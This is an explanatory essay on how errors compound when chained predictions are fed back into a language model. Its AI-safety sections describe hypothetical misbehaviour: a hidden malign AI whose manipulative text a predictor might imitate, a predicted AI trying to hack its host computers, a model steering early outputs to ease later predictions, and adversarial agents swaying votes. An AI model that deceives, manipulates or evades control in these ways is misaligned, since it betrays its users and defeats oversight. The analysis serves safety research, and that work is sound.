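# How errors build up when many human-level predictions are chained together

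## Why chain human-level predictions, and the arithmetic of their errors

Developers first train a large language model to continue text. In this stage, called pre-training, they adjust the model on a vast store of documents until, given the beginning of a document, it assigns high probability to the words that came next. A model that only predicts what comes next in some body of data, such as the text a given author would write, is a *predictor*. People can use a predictor to produce long pieces of work by asking for one modest piece at a time and joining the pieces. Later steps in such a *chain* use the output of earlier ones, so an early mistake can make the result wrong even when nearly every step is right. Researchers who study chains want to know how fast errors accumulate and what limits them.

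The argument for keeping each prediction at human level comes from work on AI safety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could safely use a very capable predictor whose inner knowledge they cannot inspect. It compares pre-training to pointing a camera at the world, where the camera is the whole process that turns events into web pages and web pages into a filtered training file. The predictor learns what that camera tends to record, which is not necessarily what is true.

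*Conditioning* a predictor means giving it a prompt, or other evidence, that determines whose output it predicts and in what circumstances. The predictor treats the prompt as an observation, and its continuation is a guess at what else would be observed in a world where that text had appeared. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). The model continued with a page explaining that no single solution exists, which is a reasonable prediction of what a page with that title would contain. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, after a research group in the field, the model produced text claiming a full solution, but this was still only a prediction of what such a report would say.

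### Why ask only for human work

A prompt is also evidence about who wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues point out that in 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Suppose a user conditions a predictor on a complete solution to alignment appearing within a year, and the chance that human researchers would write one that fast is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a powerful AI system already exists in secret, with its own aims and the means to publish whatever document the user is looking for. The AI is then ten times as likely as humans to be the author, so a faithful predictor will mostly write what that system would write, perhaps a text designed to manipulate its readers. If people had a 1 in 2 chance of producing the document, the same hidden AI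 would account for only about 1 case in 500.

These figures are only illustrative, but the argument depends on the comparison between them. The less likely people are to produce something, the more likely it is to have come from another author. This can be dangerous even if the predictor is not superhuman. Nobody should follow the advice of a human, or a human-level program, that is doing its best to act as a malign superintelligence would. One remedy Hubinger and colleagues discuss, under the heading "Ask for less", is to request only what a human would likely produce.

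All this is theoretical, and it applies to models that really are predictors. The paper's closest thing to a demonstration is weak evidence. Another GPT-3.5 model wrote an essay on the future of AI, and when the researchers prompted it to name the essay's author, it wrote "an AI writer". OpenAI had trained that model further after pre-training, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this training may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

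A *human-level step* is one request whose predicted answer a competent person could plausibly have produced. A user who makes only such requests gets no more than that person's work in any one answer. Chaining many such requests is an attempt to make up for this limit.

Suppose a user wants a study of how much the bicycle widened the area in which people in rural England found husbands and wives. The user could ask for the finished study at once or split the work into forty short tasks. The first task is to draw up a plan and a reading list. Twenty-four tasks each extract the figures from one article, eight each merge three extracts into a paragraph, four each compare two of those paragraphs, two each draft half the paper, and the last joins the halves. (A chain that branches and recombines like this is a tree.) A research assistant could do any one of the forty in an afternoon, so no single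 request makes an AI author much more probable, though together the tasks may amount to months of work. A separate worry is that requests could make an AI author much more probable once they contain the predictor's own earlier output, and Hubinger and colleagues take this seriously enough to prefer tasks that run in parallel.

### Mistakes, drift and inconsistency

The forty tasks can go wrong in three ways. One is a plain *mistake*. For example, one reader copies a distance in kilometres as if it were miles, and the wrong number ends up in the merged paragraph, the comparison and the draft. Anyone who opens the article can see which step failed.

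*Drift* has no such step. Suppose the plan is to study the distance between the homes of brides and grooms. This becomes "courtship range" in a merged paragraph and "rural mobility" in a comparison, and the finished paper is about how far villagers travelled. Each rewording was defensible, but together they changed the question the study answers.

*Inconsistency* is a contradiction between steps that each look acceptable alone. A draft may date the arrival of cheap bicycles to the 1880s in one half and the 1890s in the other, with respectable sources for both. Any two steps can contradict each other, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of steps. Forty steps make 780 pairs, and eighty make 3,160. If one pair in a thousand clashed, the forty-task study would contain 0.78 contradictions on average and the eighty-task study 3.16.

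The arithmetic that follows covers plain mistakes but not drift, because it requires each step to be either right or wrong, and a step that drifts can't be classified that way.

### From one step to the whole chain

Let p be the probability that a step comes out right, given correct input. If steps succeed or fail independently, two of them are both right with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and n of them with

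success = p^n.

To find how long a chain can be before the chance of complete success falls to some level s, set p^n = s and take logarithms of both sides. Then n × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

horizon length = ln(s) / ln(p).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula, usually with s at 50%. At 99% accuracy per step, all the steps in a 100-step chain succeed 37% of the time, and the 50% horizon is 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the horizon is 693 steps.

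| Accuracy per step | All 40 steps right | All 100 steps right | 50% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 13% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 67% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 99% | 6,931 |

When errors are rare, ln(p) is approximately minus the error rate, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by that rate, and cutting errors to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer. A small gain in accuracy can therefore lengthen the horizon greatly if accuracy is already high. Going from 80% to 80.9% lengthens it from 3.1 steps to 3.3, while going from 99% to 99.9% lengthens it from 69 to 693. Sinha and colleagues conclude that scores on short tests can seem to level off while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing fast.

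A 50% horizon is a low standard, though. For the forty-task study to be free of mistakes 99 times in 100, the error rate per step must be about 1 in 4,000. Few people copy figures out of articles that reliably, so people who build chains use methods such as voting, in which a fixed rule chooses among several attempts at the same step.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate is constant, that every error is fatal, and that none is repaired. Real chains violate all four assumptions. Some violations make a chain more reliable than the formula implies, and others make it less reliable.

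Errors are not independent when some studies are harder than others. Suppose nine studies in ten are easy and produce no errors, while in the tenth every step has a 10% chance of going wrong. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of forty-step chains contain no errors, compared with 67% in the table. The errors are concentrated in the hard studies, where a forty-step chain averages four.

A rate that changes along the way can have the opposite effect. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as their chains went on, partly because models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Some errors also aren't fatal. A wrong publication year in one extract does no harm if no later step uses the year, and a misplaced decimal may be caught at the comparison stage because it plainly differs from the figures in other articles.

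### LeCun's argument

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the formula to argue against language models as such. These models are autoregressive: they produce text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, using each token as input when choosing the next. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, defined e as the probability that any given token leaves the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1−e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. He adds on his slide that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the probability falls to one half after about 70 tokens (some fifty English words) if e is 1%, and after about 700 if e is 0.1%.

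A post on the forum LessWrong, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, quotes a commenter called Razied who supplied a mechanism. When ChatGPT comments on a game of chess, it will at some point write that the queen has been captured when the queen is still on the board. Chess books do not make that kind of error, so nothing in the training text shows how to continue after it. The model goes on as though the queen were gone, which takes it further from anything a human wrote, and eventually its moves become nonsense. Halving the error rate merely doubles the length of text that holds together. (Sinha and colleagues start from the same arithmetic and find it encouraging.)

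The bluntest reply in the discussion was that models can reason in writing before they answer, and sometimes reach a wrong result, notice it and correct it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. Razied accepted this for factual errors, but maintained that if a model's next-token probabilities differ at all from those of human text, the probability that human authors would have produced its output shrinks exponentially with length, relative to typical human text. The model would then be working far from its training data, where nothing guarantees good behaviour. The post's author accepted the mathematics but denied that it matters, because a long text only has to make sense at each step, given what came before, and need not be one that a particular population of writers would have produced.

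That answer seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a predictor can make sense of a text that already contains a blunder. Razied later pointed out that the web is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct sentences, so a model can learn to recover from those indefinitely. Recovery should be worst where, as he put it, "thinking is not done in public", because scientific papers rarely include their authors' mistakes and how they corrected them. This limits a pure predictor, which can learn to recover only from human documents.

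Part of the disagreement is over what e counts. If a token is an error only when no continuation can lead to a correct answer, then a solution that includes "this gives 14; no, 12" contains no error in LeCun's sense, because it can still end correctly. On that reading, and if e can vary from token to token, the formula is true by definition. The dispute is then about how large e is and whether it falls when a model has room to check itself. LeCun has been less categorical at times. According to notes on a talk he gave in May 2023, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a planner on top of the model, or a chain of thought, can solve the problem. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

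LeCun presented the same conclusion again in September 2025, in the same words, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Meanwhile, the chains that models can complete have grown longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's horizon length as the time a skilled human needs for a task that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to a fifth. This growth is hard to reconcile with "not fixable" as a practical forecast. It is weaker evidence about predictors, because developers trained these models well beyond pre-training, and it doesn't show whether the models make fewer errors or repair them better.

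### What repair changes

LeCun's slide cites one experimental paper in support, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It tested language models on three tasks that consist of many small operations: long multiplication, logic grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without choosing any two that are next to each other. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every intermediate step.

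Dziri and colleagues also drew each calculation as a graph and compared every intermediate value with the true one. Some values were wrong because the model had miscalculated from correct inputs, but usually more were wrong because it had calculated correctly from wrong inputs. This suggests that single operations were less of a problem than long sequences of them. However, on four-digit by two-digit multiplications, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. This doesn't fit the simple formula, which assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong. Dziri and colleagues take it as a sign that the model had memorised answers.

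Their theory allows for recovery too, and it leads to a better model of a chain than p^n. Let the work at any moment be in one of two states, right or wrong. A step turns right work wrong with probability e, the error rate, and turns wrong work right with probability r, the repair rate. If w is the chance that the work is wrong now, then after the next step it is

w × (1 − r) + (1 − w) × e.

The value settles where spoiling and mending balance, that is, where w × r = (1 − w) × e. Solving for w gives the long-run share of wrong states:

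w = e / (e + r).

With an error rate e of 1% and a repair rate r of 10%, the long-run chance that the chain is wrong is 1/11, or 9%. If the chain starts out right, this chance rises to 8.2% after twenty steps and then levels off near 9%, however long the chain runs. Without repair, it passes 63% at a hundred steps and keeps rising towards 100%. The model without repair gives the chance that a chain has made any error at all, while the model with repair gives the chance that its current state is wrong. At these rates, a chain of 400 steps has less than a 2% chance of avoiding every error, but a 91% chance of ending in the right state. The limit depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so doubling the repair rate has the same effect on it as halving the error rate, and either change lowers it from 9% to 4.8%.

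Dziri and colleagues derive the same limit but conclude that failure is close to certain. In their setting, a model that has a wrong intermediate number seldom reaches the right answer, and only by luck, so r is far smaller than e. Miranda replies that recovery can be made deliberate by having a verifier, such as the program that checks proofs in the formal language Lean, reject a bad step so that the model tries again. He proposes measuring how success falls with length in such systems. The two-state model fits if the curve levels off, and the geometric model fits if it keeps falling towards zero. He has published the proposal without results.

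A builder can't assume a repair rate of 10%. Checkers also damage good work, which adds to e. If a checker wrongly "corrects" one right state in a hundred, e rises to 2% and the long-run share of wrong states rises to 17%. Somebody or something also has to notice a fault before it can be repaired. A question that has shifted a little at each rewording is easy to miss, unlike a number that is off by a factor of ten. If the repair rate for such subtle faults is 0.1% and e is still 1%, the long-run share of wrong states is 91%.

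## Feeding a predictor's output back into the predictor

Some research has to be done in sequence because the design of one experiment depends on the results of the last. A user can get such work from a predictor in two ways. One is to ask for a document from further in the future, such as a report dated twenty years from now, which the predictor can write only by predicting everything that led up to it. The other is to ask for a short stretch of work, include the output in the next prompt, and repeat. Hubinger and colleagues consider both dangerous and would rather split the research into parts that don't depend on each other.

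Predicting a report from a distant date is dangerous because people may have built powerful AI systems by then. The later the date, the more likely it is that one of those systems wrote the report, perhaps with aims of its own. Each prediction should therefore cover only a short time, though this limits how much of the work can build on earlier work.

*Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes and rejects a scheme for getting round that limit by feeding answers back. The user asks for alignment research from five years ahead, then writes a prompt in which all of that research exists today and again asks for research from five years ahead. Four rounds would give twenty years of research, though each prediction would cover only five. The post's objection is that five years of research appearing overnight "almost guarantees that there is a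 powerful AGI involved" (AGI is an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's). Hubinger and colleagues make the same objection about a single year of research, and add that the improbability compounds when outputs become inputs.

### Why the improbability multiplies

As with a single improbable request, the predictor compares the explanation that humans wrote the text with the explanation that a powerful AI already exists in secret and is faking everything the prompt describes. Suppose human work has a 1 in 100 chance of producing each round of imported research, and the hidden AI has a 1 in a million chance of existing. Each round divides the probability of the human explanation by 100 but leaves the probability of the AI explanation unchanged, because an AI that can fake one round of research can fake four.

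| Rounds fed back | People did it all | A hidden AI faked it | Chance that the AI is the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

After three rounds the two explanations are equally likely, and after four the AI is 100 times likelier than people.

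The general rule appears in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (james.lucassen and evhub, 2022), a post whose second author is Hubinger under his username. If a condition would come true with probability x in a world without a manipulative AI, and such an AI would make it come true for certain, then setting that condition multiplies the odds on the AI by 1/x. Let q be the probability of one round under human authorship and a the probability of the hidden AI. The explanations are level after k rounds when q^k = a, so

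rounds until the odds are even = ln(a) / ln(q).

This has the same form as the horizon length for mistakes, except that q replaces the chance that a step is right. If a is still one in a million, raising q from 1/100 to 1/2 moves the crossing point from three rounds to about twenty.

A chain can reach this point even if every step is correct. Suppose experts have confirmed that all the research from the first three rounds is sound. Then p is 1, and the p^n formula gives a zero chance of failure. But the fourth prompt still describes a world in which many years' worth of research appeared with no apparent source, so the most accurate continuation is whatever a faking AI would write next. Checking the earlier steps for mistakes would not reveal this problem, and a more accurate predictor would imitate that AI more closely.

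The user can't look up a and q, because both are probabilities that the predictor assigns. Hubinger and colleagues point out that uncertainty about what other AI laboratories are doing could by itself make the value of a quite high. If a were 1 in 1,000, the AI would be ten times likelier than people after only two rounds. The predictor may also have better information than the user about, say, international politics, and assign a very low probability to a condition that the user thought mild.

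How much of this risk to accept depends on the alternative. james.lucassen and evhub assume that an honest output guarantees success and a manipulative one guarantees disaster. If people had only a 10% chance of success without the predictor, three rounds at even odds would be a better bet, but four would not. They warn that approaching such a limit would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues suggest the more cautious approach of trying less and less likely prompts and stopping once the answers no longer improve, because continuing would add risk without any gain.

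### Many short runs

If the four rounds can be run as four separate projects, each prompt contains only one event with a 1 in 100 chance, and the odds that the answer comes from a hidden AI are 1 in 10,000 each time. The chance that at least one of the four answers comes from such an AI is then about 0.04%, compared with 99% at the end of the four-round chain.

Splitting a plan across prompts does not always help, though. james.lucassen and evhub compare asking for both parts of a plan in one prompt with asking for each part in its own prompt. In their example, the easy part has a 90% chance of succeeding naturally and the hard part has a 10% chance. If the predictor starts with a 1% chance of a hidden AI, one prompt gives an honest result 89.9% of the time, and two prompts give two honest results 89.8% of the time. Their formulas imply that separate prompts are safer only if the two probabilities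 add up to less than about 1, because each new prompt adds another risk of a hidden AI.

That repeated risk also limits the number of runs. If each run has a probability p of predicting a deceptive AI, and the runs are independent, Hubinger and colleagues calculate that a user can make only about 1/p of them before expecting to meet one. At p = 0.1%, that is 1,000 runs, and the chance that at least one of the 1,000 has a bad author is

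1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%.

If the runs are fully correlated, the chance of at least one bad run stays at 0.1% however many the user makes. The average is still one bad run per thousand, as it is for independent runs, but fully correlated runs are either all bad or all fine.

Correlation is plausible because the user may not know whether deceptive AIs are likely even when the predictor has in effect inferred an answer from its training data. Either all its runs then have human authors or none do, and the user doesn't know which. If the predictor itself is unsure, each run samples an answer separately, and the risk grows with the number of runs. james.lucassen and evhub add that a manipulative AI would have a reason to keep traces of itself off the internet, which would make the predictor less certain whether the AI exists and so make the runs less correlated. They list the size of the correlation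 as an open question.

Voting, which can lower the rate of ordinary mistakes, might also reduce this risk. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues propose comparing similar runs and taking the majority answer, so that a single run with a bad author can't decide a question. With three independent runs per question and p still at 0.1%, bad authors would have a majority on about 3 questions in a million, which gives them a 0.3% chance of deciding at least one question in a thousand. But a thousand questions now take 3,000 runs, and the chance that at least one run predicts a malign AI rises to 95%. Voting is therefore safe only if a malign prediction does no harm before the vote. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this can be assumed, since the predicted AI might try to hack the computers it is running on. If the runs were fully correlated, voting would not help at all, because whenever one run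 had a bad author, the other two would as well.

Parallel runs also suit only some problems. According to *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, they should work if alignment is broad, with many subproblems that people can study separately, and should fall short if it is deep, with a long sequence of discoveries that each depend on earlier ones.

### Who plans the division

Someone has to divide the work, which was the first task in the bicycle study. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this division under sequential reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They expect this to be necessary for competitive results. Writing out steps makes it more likely that the predicted author is a good reasoner, and it splits one hard prediction into several easier ones. Neither benefit requires an AI author, so in principle the predictor can imitate a person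 who writes out their reasoning.

However, a person would divide the work to suit human strengths, which may differ from the predictor's. A predictor might recall a hundred parish registers at once yet miscount the rows in a table, while a research assistant would set aside an afternoon for the registers and no time for the counting. Hubinger and colleagues call this a serious problem. They suggest conditioning on a person whose strengths resemble the model's, but the more unusual those strengths are, the more that person resembles an AI. They also suggest predicting a person who plans the work for an AI. This keeps the predicted person human but places them in a world with AI systems, which they think is perhaps less harmful than predicting an AI.

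Early steps in a chain influence later ones, and Hubinger and colleagues describe in another footnote how a model could exploit this. A pure predictor makes each output its best guess, without regard to later outputs. A model that behaved more like an agent (a system that chooses actions to reach a goal) might choose early outputs that make later ones easier to predict. For the bicycle study, it could draw up a dull, conventional plan, because dull plans lead to predictable papers. Hubinger and colleagues think even a model that optimizes only its next prediction could do this, if it were uncertain which step of the chain it was on or would cooperate with its other copies. To a reader, the result would look like drift, with a slightly blander choice at each step. This is speculation, and they give no example of a model doing it.

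### How far the argument reaches

The table compares only two explanations, but a predictor can also consider a third, the correct one, that people wrote the material with a predictor's help. Suppose this explanation starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. After two rounds it is ten times as likely as unaided human work. Further rounds hardly change the probabilities, because a predictor can produce four rounds of research as easily as two. The hidden AI explanation, which starts at 1 in a million, never rises above about 1 in 1,000.

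Hubinger and colleagues accept that the compounding stops in this way, but they still call the outcome dangerous because the predictor's best guess at such a model may not be aligned. Also, if a predictor concludes that it is the author itself, anything it writes is a correct prediction of what it would write, so the prompt no longer restricts the answer to anything useful. The argument still shows that a predictor given a long enough chain of imported research will stop predicting a human author, but the author it predicts instead need not be malign.

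The table is also based on a hidden AI with perfect foresight. Commenting on the post by james.lucassen and evhub, Adam Jermyn objected that the AI would have to guess what the user was going to ask for. If it guessed right one time in ten, each round would multiply its odds by 10 instead of 100, and the crossing point would move from three rounds to six. Jermyn suggested that users choose at random among several conditions to make the choice harder to guess. james.lucassen replied that choosing at random among four conditions amounts to asking for a world in which any one of the four comes true, which the user could have done from the start. They agreed that, at least in simple cases, users should set the least specific condition that meets their needs.

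q depends more on what a prompt contains than on how many steps came before it. In the bicycle study, each merging task receives extracts from three articles. Historians work from notes like these every day, so a historian explains them at least as well as a hidden AI does, and the odds between the two don't change. The last task receives two half-drafts and no record of the thirty-seven tasks before them. Hubinger and colleagues write that their argument effectively rules out most factored cognition, meaning schemes that split a problem into many small reasoning tasks and recombine the answers. The argument counts against giving the predictor years of progress as though they already existed, but it is much weaker against giving it a page of notes. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* draws a similar line for the separate danger of self-fulfilling predictions. A user may read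 an answer and write new questions from it, but the trouble begins when the people being predicted consult the predictor themselves.

Ordinary handovers have limits too. People chain predictions to get a result beyond any single step, so the later prompts have to contain most of that result. If the goal is a complete solution to alignment, a late prompt will contain nine tenths of one, even if each step before it was modest. This problem doesn't arise in the bicycle study because people can produce its result themselves.

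The style of the text can also reveal that a machine wrote it. Suppose the odds that a machine wrote the notes start at 1 to 100, and a machine would be 10% more likely than a person to produce each page. The odds become even after about 48 pages. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that recognising machine text will be easier for models than writing text that passes for human. A person could remove some of the evidence by rewriting each handover, but that would take much of the labour the chain was supposed to save.

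They are more hopeful about one scheme that deliberately feeds outputs back. In *imitative amplification*, a person answers a hard question with the help of a model that handles the subquestions, developers train the model to imitate the combined answer, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. A predictor trained this way might start to predict the end result of the whole procedure. This need not be harmful, since the developers would have reached that result anyway, and it could save training time.

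But this holds only if the predictor is predicting the procedure. If it instead predicts a malign AI pretending to take part, every later model that tries to predict the outcome must also predict that AI. The person must also break each question into strictly smaller ones. In theory, only one set of answers then fits, because every chain of questions ends in one the person can answer directly. If questions refer back to each other, several sets of answers can each be self-consistent, and the early models' guesses determine which one the process settles on. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that people can always avoid such loops, and in practice the process also stops at a finite depth.

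### Models trained after pre-training

All of this assumes a model that predicts authors. A reader doubted that a model infers from a text the state of the world that produced it. Hubinger and colleagues replied that they don't expect it to do so literally, and that this picture is one of several "conceptual handles" for thinking about predictors. If models only roughly behave this way, the numbers in the table could be far off, even if the direction of the effect is right.

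Assistants such as ChatGPT are a further step away from pure prediction. Their developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Such a model may still be a predictor that behaves as if its prompt always described an author people like. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, and in 2023 they thought it plausible but uncertain.

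In its favour they cite a mathematical result by Korbak and colleagues about training that penalises a model for moving away from its pre-trained probabilities. The best model under such training gives each output a probability proportional to

pre-trained probability × exp(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. This is how one would update a belief on new evidence, with the reward as the evidence. Against it, they note that models trained with reinforcement learning often settle on one kind of answer and neglect others that are just as good, which the formula would not allow. Training might also keep the goal-seeking part of a predicted helpful character and discard the rest, leaving an agent that no longer predicts anyone.

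If the hypothesis is true, the permanent prompt may amount to "This is a very helpful AI". The predicted author is then an AI from the first word, so there is no assumption of a human author for a long chain to overturn, and what matters is which AI the model predicts. If the hypothesis is false, comparing possible authors reveals little about the model's behaviour, and Hubinger and colleagues say that none of their ways of making a predictor safe would apply. Three rounds, or any similar number, is not a forecast of when a chain of assistants will fail in either case. Developers have relied more on reinforcement learning since 2023, so applying the argument unchanged to their models is even riskier.

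*The Case for Predictive Models*, a later post on LessWrong, reports that reactions to the proposal were mostly positive but that the ideas "largely failed to gain traction". One commenter there called the safety proposal "extremely dubious", partly because they thought models were unlikely to behave as much like predictors as it requires.

Only one example supports the claim that feeding text back into a model changes the author it predicts. GPT-3.5 credited its essay on the future of AI to an AI writer when the question of authorship came after the essay, but answered "Sophia" when Hubinger and colleagues put the question first. The model may have identified its own text as machine-made, or it may have learned that a line about authorship at the end of an article usually means a machine wrote it. A better test, which they list as an open problem, would measure how the probability of "this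 was written by an AI" changes as a model works through a chain of prompts. Running it on both a pre-trained model and the assistant made from it would also show how much of the change comes from later training.

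## Voting among imitated human decisions, and the book-summary trial

Even if a predictor keeps imitating human authors throughout a chain of prompts, no matter how improbable the prompts become, those people make mistakes. In *Reliability Amplification* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how to build something dependable out of many decisions that each sometimes fail. He had proposed building strong agents through a cycle like imitative amplification, in which each round combines many copies of a weaker agent.

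Failures grow in this cycle too. If a combined agent relies on ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the combination fails 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99^10). An agent made of ten such combinations fails 63% of the time, and one more round raises that above 99.99%. Starting with a tiny error rate only delays this, because each round multiplies a small failure rate by about ten, so one in a billion becomes one in a hundred after seven rounds.

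Christiano worried more about agents that work against their users than about ordinary mistakes. In his model, a randomly drawn agent is an adversary with probability e and otherwise behaves well on every input. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary mistakes if they are independent.

### A vote of three

His remedy is to draw three agents instead of one. The three talk for a while, and then each proposes an action. They hold an approval vote, each approving as many proposals as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and ties are broken at random.

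In the ideal case, two good agents always outvote a bad one, so the vote fails only when at least two of the three are bad. Exactly two are bad with probability 3e²(1 − e), because any of the three could be the good one, and all three are bad with probability e³. The sum is

failure = 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

A majority vote among three agents reduces a 1% error rate to 0.03% if their errors are independent. Over 1,000 steps, this raises the chance that every step succeeds from 0.004% to 74%. It requires three times as many agents, plus the time they spend talking.

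| One agent fails | Vote of three fails | 1,000 steps right, one agent | 1,000 steps right, with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | 37% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.004% | 74% |
| 5% | 0.7% | almost 0 | 0.07% |
| 20% | 10.4% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 60% | 64.8% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Voting helps most when agents are already reliable, and above 50% it does harm.

Two good agents may not always recognise a bad proposal, though. If they chose at random, a lone bad agent would win a third of the time. About 3e of all votes include a lone bad agent, so the failure rate would be back at roughly e. Christiano hopes that good agents can recognise each other, or each other's good ideas, at least somewhat better than chance. If a lone bad proposal wins with probability c, the failure rate rises by 3e(1 − e)²c. With e at 1% and c at 10%, a vote fails 0.32% of the time, and the chance of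 1,000 good steps drops from 74% to 4%. Even with c at 1%, it is only 55%. Voting still helps in both cases, and Christiano points out that repeating the procedure could turn a modest advantage into a large one.

It also matters when the agents vote. Thirty agents can vote in threes on each of ten decisions, or they can form three teams that each make all ten decisions and then vote on the finished results. If each agent gets a decision wrong 1% of the time, the first arrangement fails 0.3% of the time and the second 2.6%, because each team has a 9.6% chance of making at least one mistake. Christiano's published code runs the vote directly before the step that combines the agents, which is the better order.

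### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The idea comes from computing. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, printed in 1956), John von Neumann asked how a machine could work if every part sometimes misfired. He began with a memory unit that should keep repeating a signal once it receives one. This is the two-state model of repair with equal error and repair rates. If the unit errs in 1% of cycles, the chance that it is still in the right state after 100 cycles is 57%. With more cycles, the chance approaches one half, where the unit's state gives no information about the signal it received.

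To prevent this, von Neumann ran the same data through three copies of a machine and had a further part, the majority organ, pass on whatever at least two of them reported. Let η be the error rate of each copy and ε the error rate of the majority organ. The output is then wrong with a probability of at most

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The formula holds only if the three copies err independently and give the same output when nothing is wrong. Christiano's ideal case is this formula with ε = 0.

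The extra term sets a floor on the error rate, because a result can't be more reliable than the part that delivers it. If the majority organ fails 1% of the time, repeated voting settles at an error rate of about 1.03%, however accurate the copies are. In von Neumann's example, parts that fail 8% of the time give a final error rate of about 10%. If they fail one time in six or more, voting can't stop the error rate from rising towards one half. A program can count votes with practically no errors, but in Christiano's scheme the voters also judge the proposals. If their shared failures of judgement let bad proposals through at a fixed rate, that rate limits the result in the same way.

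Von Neumann's first general design also needed a huge number of parts. Each additional stage required about three copies of everything before it, so forty stages would need around 3^40 parts, or twelve billion billion. He called this impractical and turned to another design, which carries every message on a bundle of lines and adds "restoring organs" that bring a bundle with a few wrong lines closer to agreement. A chain of model calls can avoid this growth if its vote counter is trustworthy. The counter can pass the single winning answer to all three agents at the next step, so the chain needs only three times as many agent calls as it would without voting.

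### Why deliberation is harder to protect

Copies of a thoughtful person often give different answers, whereas copies of a calculation should agree exactly. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks among the hundred at random. Three agents would give three different answers 97% of the time, leaving no majority. If the agents also can't agree on which answers are good, no procedure can bring the failure rate below 1%. Two sound drafts of a paragraph may not share a single sentence, so voting on them requires someone to judge them, and that judgement can be wrong.

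Voting is harder to use for a series of decisions. Suppose three agents each form a different plan for a project and propose a first move that suits it. The vote selects one move, and with it one agent's plan. If that agent fails later, the other two can't take over, because they don't have its plan. Christiano therefore requires the agents to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. He would also accept a plan shared by two agents if the third could arbitrate between them when one fails. In the bicycle study, one assistant might plan to organise the reading by county, another by decade and the third by social class. If they vote to begin with the county records, the other two still don't know how those records were meant to fit the final argument.

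The agents must also have similar abilities. In about 3e of the votes, at least one of the three agents is bad. If it is much cleverer than the others, it can do harm even when its own proposal loses, by casting the deciding vote for whichever of the good agents' proposals is more likely to fail in a way neither of them foresees. Good agents that are as able as the bad one can offset this by favouring the better proposal, but they can't do so against a superintelligence. The scheme therefore gives little protection against a rare, powerful adversary, such as the hidden AI that a predictor might imitate.

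Arguing also takes time. If every agent has one day, an hour spent criticising the other proposals is an hour less for its own. Voting thus makes agents more reliable but less capable, while combining them does the reverse. Christiano writes R for the factor by which voting improves reliability and Δ for the capability it costs, and R′ and Δ′ for the reliability that combining agents loses and the capability it gains. Alternating the two makes progress if

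Δ′ / log(R′) > Δ / log(R).

The capability gained for each unit of reliability lost must exceed the capability lost for each unit of reliability regained. He thought this "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". R also varies with the error rate. In the ideal case, it is about 34 when agents fail 1% of the time but only 3.6 when they fail 10% of the time, which is too small to undo a tenfold combination.

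Talking before a vote may also make the voters less independent. *Voting, Deliberation and Truth* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2016) compares majority voting on yes-or-no questions with discussion that continues until everyone agrees. Condorcet's jury theorem supports voting because it shows that a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as their number grows, if each is right more often than wrong. A consensus may satisfy everyone and still be far from the truth. Christiano needs discussion to compare free-form proposals, but a persuasive mistake can spread through discussion as easily as a correction.

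### Hard questions and misunderstood ones

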